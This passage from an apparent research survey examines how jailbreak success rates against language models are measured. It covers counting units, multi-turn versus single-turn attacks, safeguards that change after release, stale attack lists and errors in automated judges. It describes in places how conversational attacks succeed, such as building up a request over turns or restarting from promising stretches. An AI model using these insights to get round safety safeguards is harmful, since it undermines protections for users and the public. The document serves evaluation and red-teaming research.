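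Prompt difficulty also varies by topic, so success rates for different topics may not be comparable. The wide gap between the success rates for murder and bomb threats in Cisco's study may reflect the prompts more than the models, because Conley and Chang deliberately included challenging prompts in sensitive areas such as violence.

The attackers in these tests range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 to paid professionals, and a better attacker usually succeeds more often against the same target. *EvalSafetyGap* asks testers to report whether the attacker can see policy signals that are normally hidden, since these could help the attacker learn from a refusal.

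Testers also differ in whether they score a single attack across all requests or allow a different attack for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that different papers use the same term, "Top-1", for both methods. Suppose a tester has two attacks, each of which succeeds on a different half of the requests. The success rate is 100% if the tester counts every request on which either attack works, but 50% if the tester reports only the better attack's rate.

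Conley and Chang tested models without a system prompt or filters, whereas the Government Accountability Office attacked finished chatbots. A system prompt can make a large difference. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude.ai system prompt alone raised one model's score on self-harm conversations by 34 points.

### One table, several possible trends

The table puts the main studies in order of publication. The judges differed as well.

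| Published | Study | Systems attacked | Unit counted | Attempts, turns and stopping rule | Requests | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4; Gemini Pro | Run | One run of up to 10 rounds | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 56.2%; 82.6% |
| Apr 2024 | Same experiment | GPT-4; Gemini Pro | Request | Any of 10 runs | Same 50 | GPT-4 | 98%; 100% |
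| Aug 2024 | Li, Han and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with four experimental defences, no filters | Request | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 240 from HarmBench | Professionals | 51.7% to 87.9% |
| Nov 2025 | Chang and colleagues | 8 open-weight models | Attack | One multi-turn attack | Cisco's collection | Language model | 25.86% to 92.78% |
| Dec 2025 | Young | 10 open-weight models | Request | Any of 6 conversations of up to 5 turns | 100 harmful requests | DeepSeek V3.1 | 42% to 100% |
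| Dec 2025 | Davies | Two unnamed systems, six months apart | Working time | Until a universal jailbreak | Biological misuse | Human expert | 10 minutes; 7 hours |
| May 2026 | Conley and Chang | 15 closed models, no system prompt or filters | Attack | One attack, about 4.8 per conversation | Cisco's collection | Adaptive attacker | 7.89% to 88.30% |
| Jul 2026 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | 4 closed models, filters possible | Money | Until a universal jailbreak | 360 on weapons and cyberattacks | Attacks fixed in advance | Under $300 for two; two held |
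| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, no filters, without and with a system prompt | Conversation | One conversation | Child-safety scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16%; 0% |
| Nov 2026 | Government Accountability Office | 4 finished chatbots | Attack plan | Under 12 hours | Two scenarios | Government testers | 4 of 4 |
| Dec 2026 | Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra; Gemini 4 Neon | Attempt | One attempt, single-turn or multi-turn | Private requests on chemical weapons | Attacks from public contests | 1.4%; 5.7% |

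Most of the safe comparisons are between systems in the same row. No two rows from separate studies match on every condition.

The table can easily mislead, as its figures for OpenAI models show. Jailbreaks succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4 in April 2024, 24.68% of Cisco's attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in May 2026, and 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in December. The apparent seventyfold improvement in under three years comes from comparing a GPT-4 figure that allows ten runs per request with an Astra figure that allows one attempt.

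Someone who wanted to show no progress could compare GPT-4's 56.2% success rate per run with Astra's chance of about 51% of at least one break in 50 independent attempts on chemical requests. Using biological requests would raise Astra's figure to 77% and make the newer model look worse. Neither comparison measures a trend, because each sets a rate per run against a rate over 50 attempts.

The drop in the average multi-turn success rate between Cisco's two studies could be entirely due to which models Cisco chose. The rate was 64% in the first study, which covered open-weight models, and about 28% in the second, six months later, which covered closed models. No model appeared in both. The two studies otherwise look like the best candidates for joining into a trend, because the same company ran both, used the same five types of strategy and counted attacks.

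Cisco draws a more modest link between the two studies. It says that in both, the models with the widest gaps between single-turn and multi-turn results tended to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, while models with narrower gaps tended to come from companies that emphasise safety. This compares models within each study, so the two sets of rates don't have to be on the same scale, but it depends on Cisco's judgement of what each company emphasises.

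A table in *EvalSafetyGap* shows the danger of mixing sources. It converts public evidence on ten models to scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. For resistance to 100 attempts, Mistral Large 3 scores 0.48 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.37, yet Young's attack succeeded against Mistral Large 3 on every request. The survey classes eight of the ten resistance scores as indirect estimates. It presents the table as an illustration and warns readers not to use it as a ranking.

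### Models that change after release

Even an exact repeat of an old test may measure a different system, because developers keep adjusting their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of this. BioTIER has 542 prompts and scores models separately on refusing hazardous prompts and answering benign ones. SecureBio also used it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

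SecureBio first noticed the problem while writing up the benchmark, when it reran the prompts on one leading model from each of four developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen from 46% to 74%. In the first run the model itself had refused the requests, but in the rerun almost all the refusals were blocks by a classifier in Google's interface. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter without changing the model's name.

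In October 2026, SecureBio began running the test regularly. Between early October and early November, Grok 4.7's refusal score, the share of hazardous prompts it refused, fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing nearly all the hazardous prompts, but the share of benign prompts it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% within a week. That fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms from its classifiers. SecureBio traces both changes to blocks in the developers' interfaces.

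These shifts are large enough to mislead someone comparing generations. Suppose xAI released a successor to Grok 4.7 that refused 84% of the hazardous prompts in November. That would be a lower rate than Grok 4.7's in early October but a higher one than Grok 4.7's in November. A tester who reused the October result, instead of running both models on the same day, would wrongly conclude that the successor refused less often.

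BioTIER, however, measures refusals of direct requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. A system that refuses more often could be just as easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek and Kimi show. Most of the other models that SecureBio followed were stable, though it followed them for only a month. The evidence shows that safeguards can change quickly under an unchanged model name, but it does not show how often these changes alter multi-turn success rates.

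A tester who keeps a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and its settings can run exactly the same model again years later. With a closed model, the tester depends on the developer to keep the old version available and to disclose any changes to the system around it.

### Comparisons within one test

Most of these objections do not apply when the same team tests an old model and its successor at the same time, because both models then face the same requests, attacker, turn limit and stopping rule, and both success rates use the same unit. Cisco's four pairs and OpenAI's reruns on earlier models meet these conditions, and FAR.AI's pairs nearly do. For example, the critics have given no good reason to dismiss the 21-point fall in success rate between Amazon's two models just because other researchers count successes differently.

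A shared setup doesn't guarantee a fair result. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. Conley and Chang caution that their ranking could change with new runs, more attacks or model updates.

The ranking can even depend on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With a single attempt per request, attacks succeed on 10% of requests against A and 5% against B. With 50 independent attempts, the rate is still 10% for A but rises to 92% for B. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker makes.

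The remedy is to report success rates at several numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting these rates as a curve and giving the unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack, to show what the attack adds. *EvalSafetyGap* says testers should also choose the numbers of attempts in advance, because otherwise they can pick whichever point on the curve looks best.

Separate studies might also be linked through models that appear in both. Cisco's open-weight study and Young's have two in common, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek V3.1. If *p* is Cisco's success rate per attack and *q* is Young's rate per request, the number of independent Cisco attacks needed to match Young's result is:

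*k* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

*k* is about 3.0 for GPT-OSS 20B, with rates of 39.66% and 78%, and about 2.9 for DeepSeek V3.1, with rates of 79.65% and 99%. These similar values suggest that one of Young's trials was equivalent to roughly three of Cisco's attacks.

The result could easily be luck, though. If DeepSeek had been jailbroken on 98 of Young's 100 requests instead of 99, *k* would be about 2.5, and if it had been jailbroken on all 100, no finite value of *k* would fit. The two studies also used different requests and judges. A reliable conversion would need many more shared models, most of them with success rates well below 100%. Still, the difficulty of combining separate tests seems partly practical, and researchers could reduce it by including a few of the same older models in every new study.

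### Attacks that go stale

Keeping a test unchanged for years also creates a problem, because developers can train against the attacks in it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that includes a public benchmark in the training data for its next model. Rerunning the benchmark on that model repeats the same procedure, but the new score no longer measures the same thing.

Suppose 40% of the attacks on a fixed list work against the old model, and the developer trains the new model to resist half of the successful ones. The measured success rate falls to 20%. If the training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks, new ones may still work 40% of the time, and the apparent improvement will provide almost no protection against an attacker who uses them.

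A fixed list of attacks can favour the newer model even if its developer has never seen the list, because the attacks may have been made for an older model, as in OpenAI's fixed-prompt test of GPT-6 Astra.

Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unmodified on the next. This result is more informative than a fall in the success rate would have been, because an attack that failed might have done so simply because it was old. A fixed list of attacks is therefore better for showing that a known weakness remains than for showing that a model has become more resistant in general.

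*EvalSafetyGap* suggests combining a stable core of test items with new ones that developers haven't seen, dating each release of the test, and having people check the results periodically. However, replacing items makes results harder to compare over time. Keeping items private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test, while publishing them shortens their useful life.

Gray Swan's tracker, which combines private test items with attacks from public contests, could become one of the best long-term series, but it is still new. If Gray Swan adds newly discovered attacks, it will have to test older models on them too for later scores to be comparable with today's. Its prompt-injection benchmark has already reached version 2.0.

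Adaptive attackers are less likely to become outdated, so the fairest approach is probably to have the same attacker start from scratch against both generations, with equal time or computing power for each. Testers have to compare closed models while the developer still offers both.

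## Whether a conversation does more than repeated attempts

An attacker can get up to ten chances at a harmful reply by sending ten messages in one conversation or one message in each of ten separate chats. Researchers disagree about whether the conversation adds anything beyond those extra chances. The title of a paper by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, suggests a sceptical answer. Other researchers think a model's memory of earlier turns is a separate weakness, because an attacker can use it to make a forbidden request look like the natural next step.

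If multi-turn jailbreaks are mostly repeated attempts, a model that gets better at refusing single messages should also become harder to jailbreak in conversation, and inexpensive single-turn tests can track progress. If the model's memory of earlier turns is a separate weakness, single-turn scores could improve for years while multi-turn scores stay flat.

A multi-turn attack can have a higher success rate than a single-turn one simply because it makes more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack, reports success rates of 86% within five turns and 35% in one, and attributes the difference to adaptation and gradual steering. But five independent messages that each work 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, of cases, so by this estimate the conversation added nothing.

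The 88% estimate depends on all requests being equally hard. If instead 35% of the requests always worked and the rest never did, the conversation would account for all 51 extra points. The actual effect lies between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the two published rates. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that resampling alone raises measured success, so repetition probably explains part of the gain.

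### How much of a multi-turn score comes from extra tries

Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on four models with two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original rules and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% with the larger budget to 45.9% with the smaller one, and that of X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating AI agents, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's success rate barely changed, at 24.1% and 24.8%.

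They also found that rerunning one strategy with random variation eventually worked about as well as planning a new strategy for every run. So for some attacks, much of the success comes from trying many variations, as the sceptics would expect. But the experiment included no single-turn attacks, so it can't show whether the same number of separate messages would have worked as well.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the budget. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of attacks by the final reply alone, and also by whether any of the first ten replies was harmful. An attack called GOAT averaged 17.6% across five models under the first rule and 63.0% under the second. The second rule gives a long conversation up to ten chances, so its results aren't comparable with those of a single message judged once. But scoring may not explain the whole 45-point difference,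 because another attack scored much lower under the second rule against one model, which is impossible if both scores come from the same conversations.

Some attacks called multi-turn make little use of the conversation. In *PsychJail* (2026), the attacker had up to five turns, but its successes usually came on the first. The mean successful turn was between 1.20 and 1.37 for each of the four target models. The attacker's training rewarded early success, so other attackers may need more turns. With successes this early, the attack's success rate is weak evidence of how well the models resist long conversations.

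### The same message with and without a history

A more direct test is to keep the final message fixed and remove everything before it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran this test on seven models in *Automating Deception*. They credit Yang and colleagues with asking whether the history is necessary. GPT-5 wrote 1,500 five-message scripts, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each tested model received the full script in one conversation and, separately, the last message alone.

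The final column shows the estimated number of times the last message would have to be sent independently to match the full conversation's success rate on illegal activities. The estimate uses the same formula as the earlier comparison of Cisco's and Young's results, and again assumes that all requests are equally hard.

| Model | Illegal, with history | Illegal, without | Offensive, with history | Offensive, without | Copies needed to match (illegal) |
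|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | under 1 |

The multi-turn attack used five messages and the single-turn attack used one. But the script was fixed, so the attacker couldn't learn from the replies, and the first four messages set up the final request instead of repeating it. The conversation history itself therefore made a difference for several models, most of all GPT-4o Mini.

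For four of the five GPT models, sending the final message alone fewer than three times might have worked as well as the five-message conversation. These estimates are minimums because requests differ in difficulty. For GPT-4o Mini the minimum is 58 attempts, which is hard to explain if a conversation only works as repeated attempts. Claude's estimate of 17 is unreliable because it rests on a single success without the conversation history.

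The table also shows that single-turn tests can miss an improvement between generations, although the usual worry is that they miss a weakness. On illegal activities, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o without conversation history, but with history the attack success rate fell by 15.5 points. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the rate without history rose from 0.7% to 11.6%, while the rate with history fell from 33.5% to 24.1%. This was not true of offensive content, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in both conditions. Developers have since released successors to all seven models.

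Results from two other experiments differ on how much the format matters. Gibbs and colleagues found similar average success rates for identical content sent as one message or several. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that, on every model tested, the same material worked better as a simulated dialogue than as one long message.

### How much of the history an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest messages from successful attacks and replayed the rest in a new conversation, with the target model writing fresh replies. They looked for the smallest number of final messages that worked as well as the full attack. For attacks of three or more turns, about half the messages were enough on average.

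In their results for two-turn attacks, the average share of messages needed was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. A two-turn attack needs either one message or both, so if *s* is the share of attacks that worked with the last message alone, the average is 1 − *s*/2. The last message alone was therefore enough in 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks. Five-turn X-Teaming attacks, however, needed between two and three messages on average.

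Wei and colleagues caution that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to discover the later ones. Their method may also underestimate how much history matters. Each shortened conversation gets a new random reply, and the method reports the shortest one that works, so a lucky reply can make the removed turns look unnecessary.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed one earlier turn at a time from successful attacks and asked the target for a new final reply. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases. This figure probably overstates how often the removed turn mattered, because some of the new replies might have been refusals even with the full history. The two studies have opposite biases but give fairly similar results. Once the attacker has found the right messages, a good part of a typical conversation is unnecessary, but not all of it.

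Keeping the conversation history can also hurt the attacker. Wei et al. gave failed X-Teaming attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna five more turns. Success rose by 8.2 points when the attacker kept the whole conversation, and by 20.1 points when it restarted from a shortened version of the most promising stretch. Finding that shorter version took extra messages, so the comparison isn't quite fair. He et al. likewise found that attacks on GPT-OSS 20B rarely recovered from an early refusal, although attacks on the older Qwen2.5 7B could. The conversation history may therefore become more useful to the defender as models get better at holding to a refusal.

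### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks side by side

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the larger claims for conversation. In its comparison, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single messages, and the gap grew as the conversations lengthened from two turns to six. The collection contains 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests.

The comparison favours conversation in two ways. A script of up to six messages counts as one attempt. Song and colleagues also kept only scripts that had already succeeded against most of a panel of trial models, while a different attack program wrote the single messages. Scripts selected this way would probably have an advantage whatever their length.

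An appendix to the paper reports a fairer test, in which the attack generator wrote conversations for 50 requests from outside the collection. Across three small models, success averaged 10.0% for the original single messages, 17.5% for conversations of two to six turns and 16.5% for seven to ten turns. Sending each single message twice could have raised the single-message rate to as much as 19%. The gain from conversation is therefore no larger than a second try might give, and it didn't grow with length. However, the sample is small, and the generator had trained mainly on conversations of up to six turns.

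In one study, He and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same requests with the same judge, although differences in how many messages each attack sent could still affect the results. The table shows their HarmBench results for the attacks that needed no training on conversations.

| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71% | 47% | 4% |
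| Jailbreak-R1 | Single-turn | 46% | 34% | 3% |
| PAIR | Single-turn | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| MUSE-A | Multi-turn | 52% | 18% | 7% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 47% | 38% | 36% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 35% | 30% | 41% |

On the two older models, the best single-turn attack beat all four conversational ones. GPT-OSS 20B, the newest of the three, almost completely resisted single-turn attacks, but X-Teaming and ActorAttack worked about as well on it as on the others. If that pattern holds more widely, both sides could be right about different periods, with conversation adding little while single messages still worked and becoming important once developers had learned to block them.

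One model is weak evidence for such a simple historical trend, especially since the three models come from different developers. The advantage also depends heavily on the attack, since Crescendo and MUSE-A did only slightly better than single messages on GPT-OSS 20B.

*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle payments, gives a more extreme example of one technique raising an average. In one family of attacks, the model made a forbidden transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn ones. The other five families together produced 9 successes in 34,453 single-turn attempts and 18 in 32,730 multi-turn ones. Across all six families, multi-turn attempts succeeded about 14 times as often as single-turn ones, but without the first family the ratio is about two. The test measured forbidden payments rather than forbidden answers, but an average over jailbreak techniques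 could mislead in the same way.

Feng and colleagues tested much newer models. Ready-made attacks, both single-turn and multi-turn, succeeded on at most 6.3% of requests to GPT-6 Astra. The team also trained three attackers specifically against each target. Two of these did far better against Astra than the ready-made attacks, but the third, He and colleagues' TRACE, succeeded on only about 4% of requests. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto, which reacts to the target's replies, succeeded on 53.5% of requests to GPT-5.4 and 38.4% of requests to GPT-6 Astra. SEMA, an older method that writes the whole conversation in advance, succeeded on 40.9% and 26.4%, respectively.

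SEMA-Auto and SEMA were trained anew against each model, so their results are good evidence that Astra resists multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.4 did. Each method's success rate was about 15 points lower on Astra, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points for 159 requests. SEMA-Auto beat SEMA by 12 or 13 points on each model, but its ability to react to the model's replies can't be the whole reason, because TRACE also reacts and did worse than SEMA. Feng and colleagues didn't train a single-turn attacker in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether resistance to single-turn attacks improved as much.

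### Cisco's gaps in both directions

Cisco's study of 15 closed models covers newer models from more developers, but its results are harder to interpret. The success rate was 55.25 percentage points higher in conversations than with single messages for Gemini 3 Pro, but 34.74 points lower for Nova Lite.

Neither theory predicts the fall for Nova Lite. Extra attempts at the same request can't reduce the chance that at least one succeeds, and a special weakness to conversation should raise the rate. The most likely explanation is that the two tests differed in their requests and methods. The single-turn test used fixed prompts, and the multi-turn test used a separate set of adaptive attacks. Conley and Chang call the design "comparative rather than causal".

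The increases do not settle the question either. If a conversation were equivalent to a fixed number of single attempts, that number should be similar for every model. The formula gives about 10 for GPT-5.4, 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. The number may vary because models differ in how well they handle conversations, or because the fixed prompts suited some models better.

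### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would use the same requests, judge and number of messages throughout, and would vary only what the attacker and the target can remember. It needs three conditions:

- **Repetition:** the attacker sends its best single message *K* times, each in a new chat.
- **Learning:** the attacker reads each reply and rewrites its message, but still starts a new chat every time.
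- **Conversation:** the attacker does the same, and the target keeps the history.

Withdrawn messages and restarts would count towards *K*, and in every condition a harmful reply to any of the *K* messages would count as a success. If *R*, *L* and *C* are the three success rates, *L* − *R* measures how much the attacker's learning adds to the success rate, and *C* − *L* measures how much the target's memory adds.

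Existing studies make only part of this comparison. Jain and colleagues let attackers learn against agents with no memory of earlier rounds, while Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the conversation history but not the attacker's ability to learn. An attacker trained only on conversations would probably do badly when every message starts a new chat, so experimenters should also train a separate attacker for each condition, using the same amount of computing power.

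For trends, the important quantity is the change in *C* − *L* from a model to its successor. If *C* − *L* stays near zero, single-turn tests that let the attacker learn are enough to track progress. If it grows while *R* falls, developers are improving defenses against single messages more than defenses against conversations. The GPT-OSS result is weak evidence of this. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is weak evidence of the opposite, since the effect of history on illegal requests shrank from 32 points to 15.

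Such a test would have to be larger than most of those above. With success rates near 50%, it would need about 390 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions. To have the same chance of detecting a ten-point change in that difference between two generations, it would need about 780, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares results request by request. With ten messages per request, three conditions and two models, 780 requests would require about 47,000 messages, roughly 1.5 times the number of single-turn prompts Cisco sent in its 2026 study.

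## Whether changes in the judge create or hide a trend

Two tests can use the same requests, attacker and number of messages and still give different success rates because their judges differ. Judge drift is a change in the measured success rate caused by the judge or its criteria rather than by the model under attack. If judges became stricter between 2024 and 2026, published success rates would have fallen even if no model had improved.

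### From refusal keywords to evidence in the reply

Early automated judges searched each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted anything without one as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes two later methods. Some researchers reused classifiers that detect toxic content, which can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language. Others asked a language model whether the attack had worked, and later gave that model a detailed rubric or had it score each part of the request separately.

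The best-known rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A model reads the forbidden request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing reply with no useful content therefore scores zero, just as a refusal does.

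To test the StrongREJECT rubric, researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak and took the median rating for each reply. On average, keyword matching scored replies 0.484 higher than people did, asking a model for a yes or no scored them 0.354 higher, and the judge used in the PAIR attack scored them 0.152 higher. StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 higher, and the classifier that comes with HarmBench 0.013 higher.

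The older judges overestimated jailbreak success partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

Switching from keyword matching to StrongREJECT could therefore lower a measured success rate by tens of percentage points. But StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier both appeared in February 2024, two months before Crescendo, so this switch explains little of the multi-turn results, and differences among later judges explain more.

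### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Let *t* be the true share of attacks that succeed, *s* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes (the false-positive rate). Real successes add *st* to the observed rate, and failures add *f*(1 − *t*):

observed rate = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Suppose 2% of attacks on a model truly succeed and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes, the observed success rate is 6.7%. With a judge that miscounts only 1% of the failed attacks, it is 2.8%. A developer that switched from the first judge to the second between two equally robust models would report that the success rate had more than halved.

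Keeping a lenient judge can hide progress instead. If the true rate falls from 10% to 2%, the rate measured with a judge with *s* = 90% and *f* = 5% falls from 13.5% to 6.7%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a twofold one. The distortion is worst for the best-protected models, because nearly every attack on them fails and any failed attack can be a false positive.

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference between their observed attack success rates is (*s* − *f*)(*t*₁ − *t*₂), where *s* is the share of successful attacks it marks as successful, *f* is the share of failed attacks it marks as successful, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the true success rates. Since *s* − *f* can't exceed 1, such a judge can shrink a real difference but can't create one, apart from chance. A uniformly lenient judge therefore can't explain the 21-point fall between Amazon's two models in Cisco's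 study, though a judge whose error rates differed between the models could.

Solving the first equation for *t* gives a correction:

*t* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges, estimating *s* from replies that people labelled as successes and *f* from replies they labelled as failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the labelled set that makes the interval narrower.

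The correction needs many labels when success rates are low. If the judge flagged two of 200 attacks that people labeled as failures, the estimate of *f* is 1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An observed rate of 2.8% could then correspond to a true rate of 3% or of zero. Estimating *s* is even harder, because a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about 20 real successes if the true rate is 2%. Testers can label extra flagged replies, but they must correct for that selection and also label some unflagged replies to find successes the judge missed.

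A weak judge also makes the corrected rate less precise. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/(*s* − *f*)², so a judge with *s* − *f* = 0.3 gives nine times the variance of one with 0.9. According to the same paper, using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison between them if the judge's error rates differ from model to model.

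### Why conversations are harder to judge

A single-turn test gives the judge one reply, but in a conversation the harm may be spread over several, none of which looks serious alone. *THRD* (2026), a defence, treats a partly helpful reply as a possible sign that the conversation is moving towards a complete violation, though rarely as one in itself. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), harm scores for three models rose sharply when a simulated user built up a harmful objective over several turns instead of stating it at once. A judge that reads only the last reply may miss some of that build-up.

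A judge also needs the earlier turns to interpret a follow-up question such as "explain the second step." *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) added a second judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, that read the preceding exchange, because the usual judge couldn't score such questions. Li and colleagues note in their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks that the simplest designs pass only the latest reply to the judge, while others combine material from several conversations. The choice of design could change whether the same transcript counts as a success.

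Judging every turn also creates more chances for false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations. These false positives could account for part of the measured gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

Tests of judges on real multi-turn transcripts give mixed results. The most worrying come from Song and colleagues, who used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and GPT-4o mini to score scripted conversations. On CoSafe, an older set of conversations, the success rate against GPT-4.1 mini was 1.9% according to Llama Guard and 55.2% according to GPT-4o mini. The choice of judge also changed the order of the models. On the team's own MultiBreak conversations, a small DeepSeek model was the most vulnerable of five under Llama Guard, at 83.3%, and the least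 vulnerable under GPT-4o mini, at 26.6%.

The team then had people check a sample of replies from each model. The published agreement figures are all consistent with samples of 149 replies. If that was the sample size, the GPT judge caught 127 of 138 real successes against GPT-4.1 mini but only 5 of 134 against the DeepSeek model. Llama Guard's false-positive rate ranged from zero on GPT-4.1 mini to 60% on DeepSeek, though the 60% is based on only about 15 harmless replies. The error rates differ too much between models for a single correction to work for all of them.

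*ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three model judges against 279 multi-turn conversations that two cybersecurity PhD students had labelled. It compared the judges by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks flagged as successful that really were with the share of successful attacks that the judge flagged. GPT-OSS 20B scored 86%, GPT-4o mini 66% and Qwen3 8B 62%. The judge also guides the attacker in this system, so a poor judge can weaken the attack as well as mismeasure its success.

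Other teams found fewer problems with their judges. Kumarappan and Mujoo report 98.0% agreement between their single judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and people. *MJ* (2026) compared three judges. Success rates differed somewhat between them, but the order of the models was largely the same, and GPT-OSS 20B was much more resistant than four older models under all three. High agreement is easier to reach when most replies clearly refuse or clearly comply.

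That may also explain the results of *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small experiment with 15 conversations against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The three models also served as judges. They agreed on all four jailbreaks and disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate.

### JailMeter and its falling success rates

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that looks for evidence in the reply before reaching a verdict. The judge counts an attack as a success only if the reply captures the intent of the original request and answers it completely. Help with half of a dangerous task would therefore count as a failure, although it might be useful to an attacker.

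The system divides the work among five roles, all played by GPT-4o mini. One splits the reply into units of meaning, and a second picks out those that bear on the forbidden request. Two more rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and send back comments. The second then revises its selection for as long as this score improves, up to a fixed number of rounds:

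quality = relevance − *β* × (1 − conciseness)

Huang and colleagues recommend *β* = 0.5, though the choice made little difference. The fifth role receives only the final selection and decides whether it satisfies the request. Using only the selection excludes the role-play, code and other padding that a jailbreak often produces and that can mislead a judge. The process takes about ten model calls per reply, so the team also trained a small open-weight model to imitate it in a single call.

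To measure how well JailMeter agrees with people, the team collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, leaving out explicit refusals because they are easy to judge. Three people labelled a sample of 100 and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). JailMeter matched the human labels on 97.27% of the replies, and its small version matched them on 95.15%.

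According to Mu, people labelled 73 of the 330 replies (22.1%) as successes. We can combine that count with the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report for each judge to calculate the judge's error rates and the success rate it would have produced for these replies.

| Judge | Real successes caught (*s*) | Failures wrongly counted (*f*) | Success rate on these replies |
|---|---|---|---|
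| Llama Guard with a keyword filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| JailMeter, small version | 90.4% | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| HarmBench prompt | 80.8% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84.9% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
| Judge from the PastTense attack | 75.3% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

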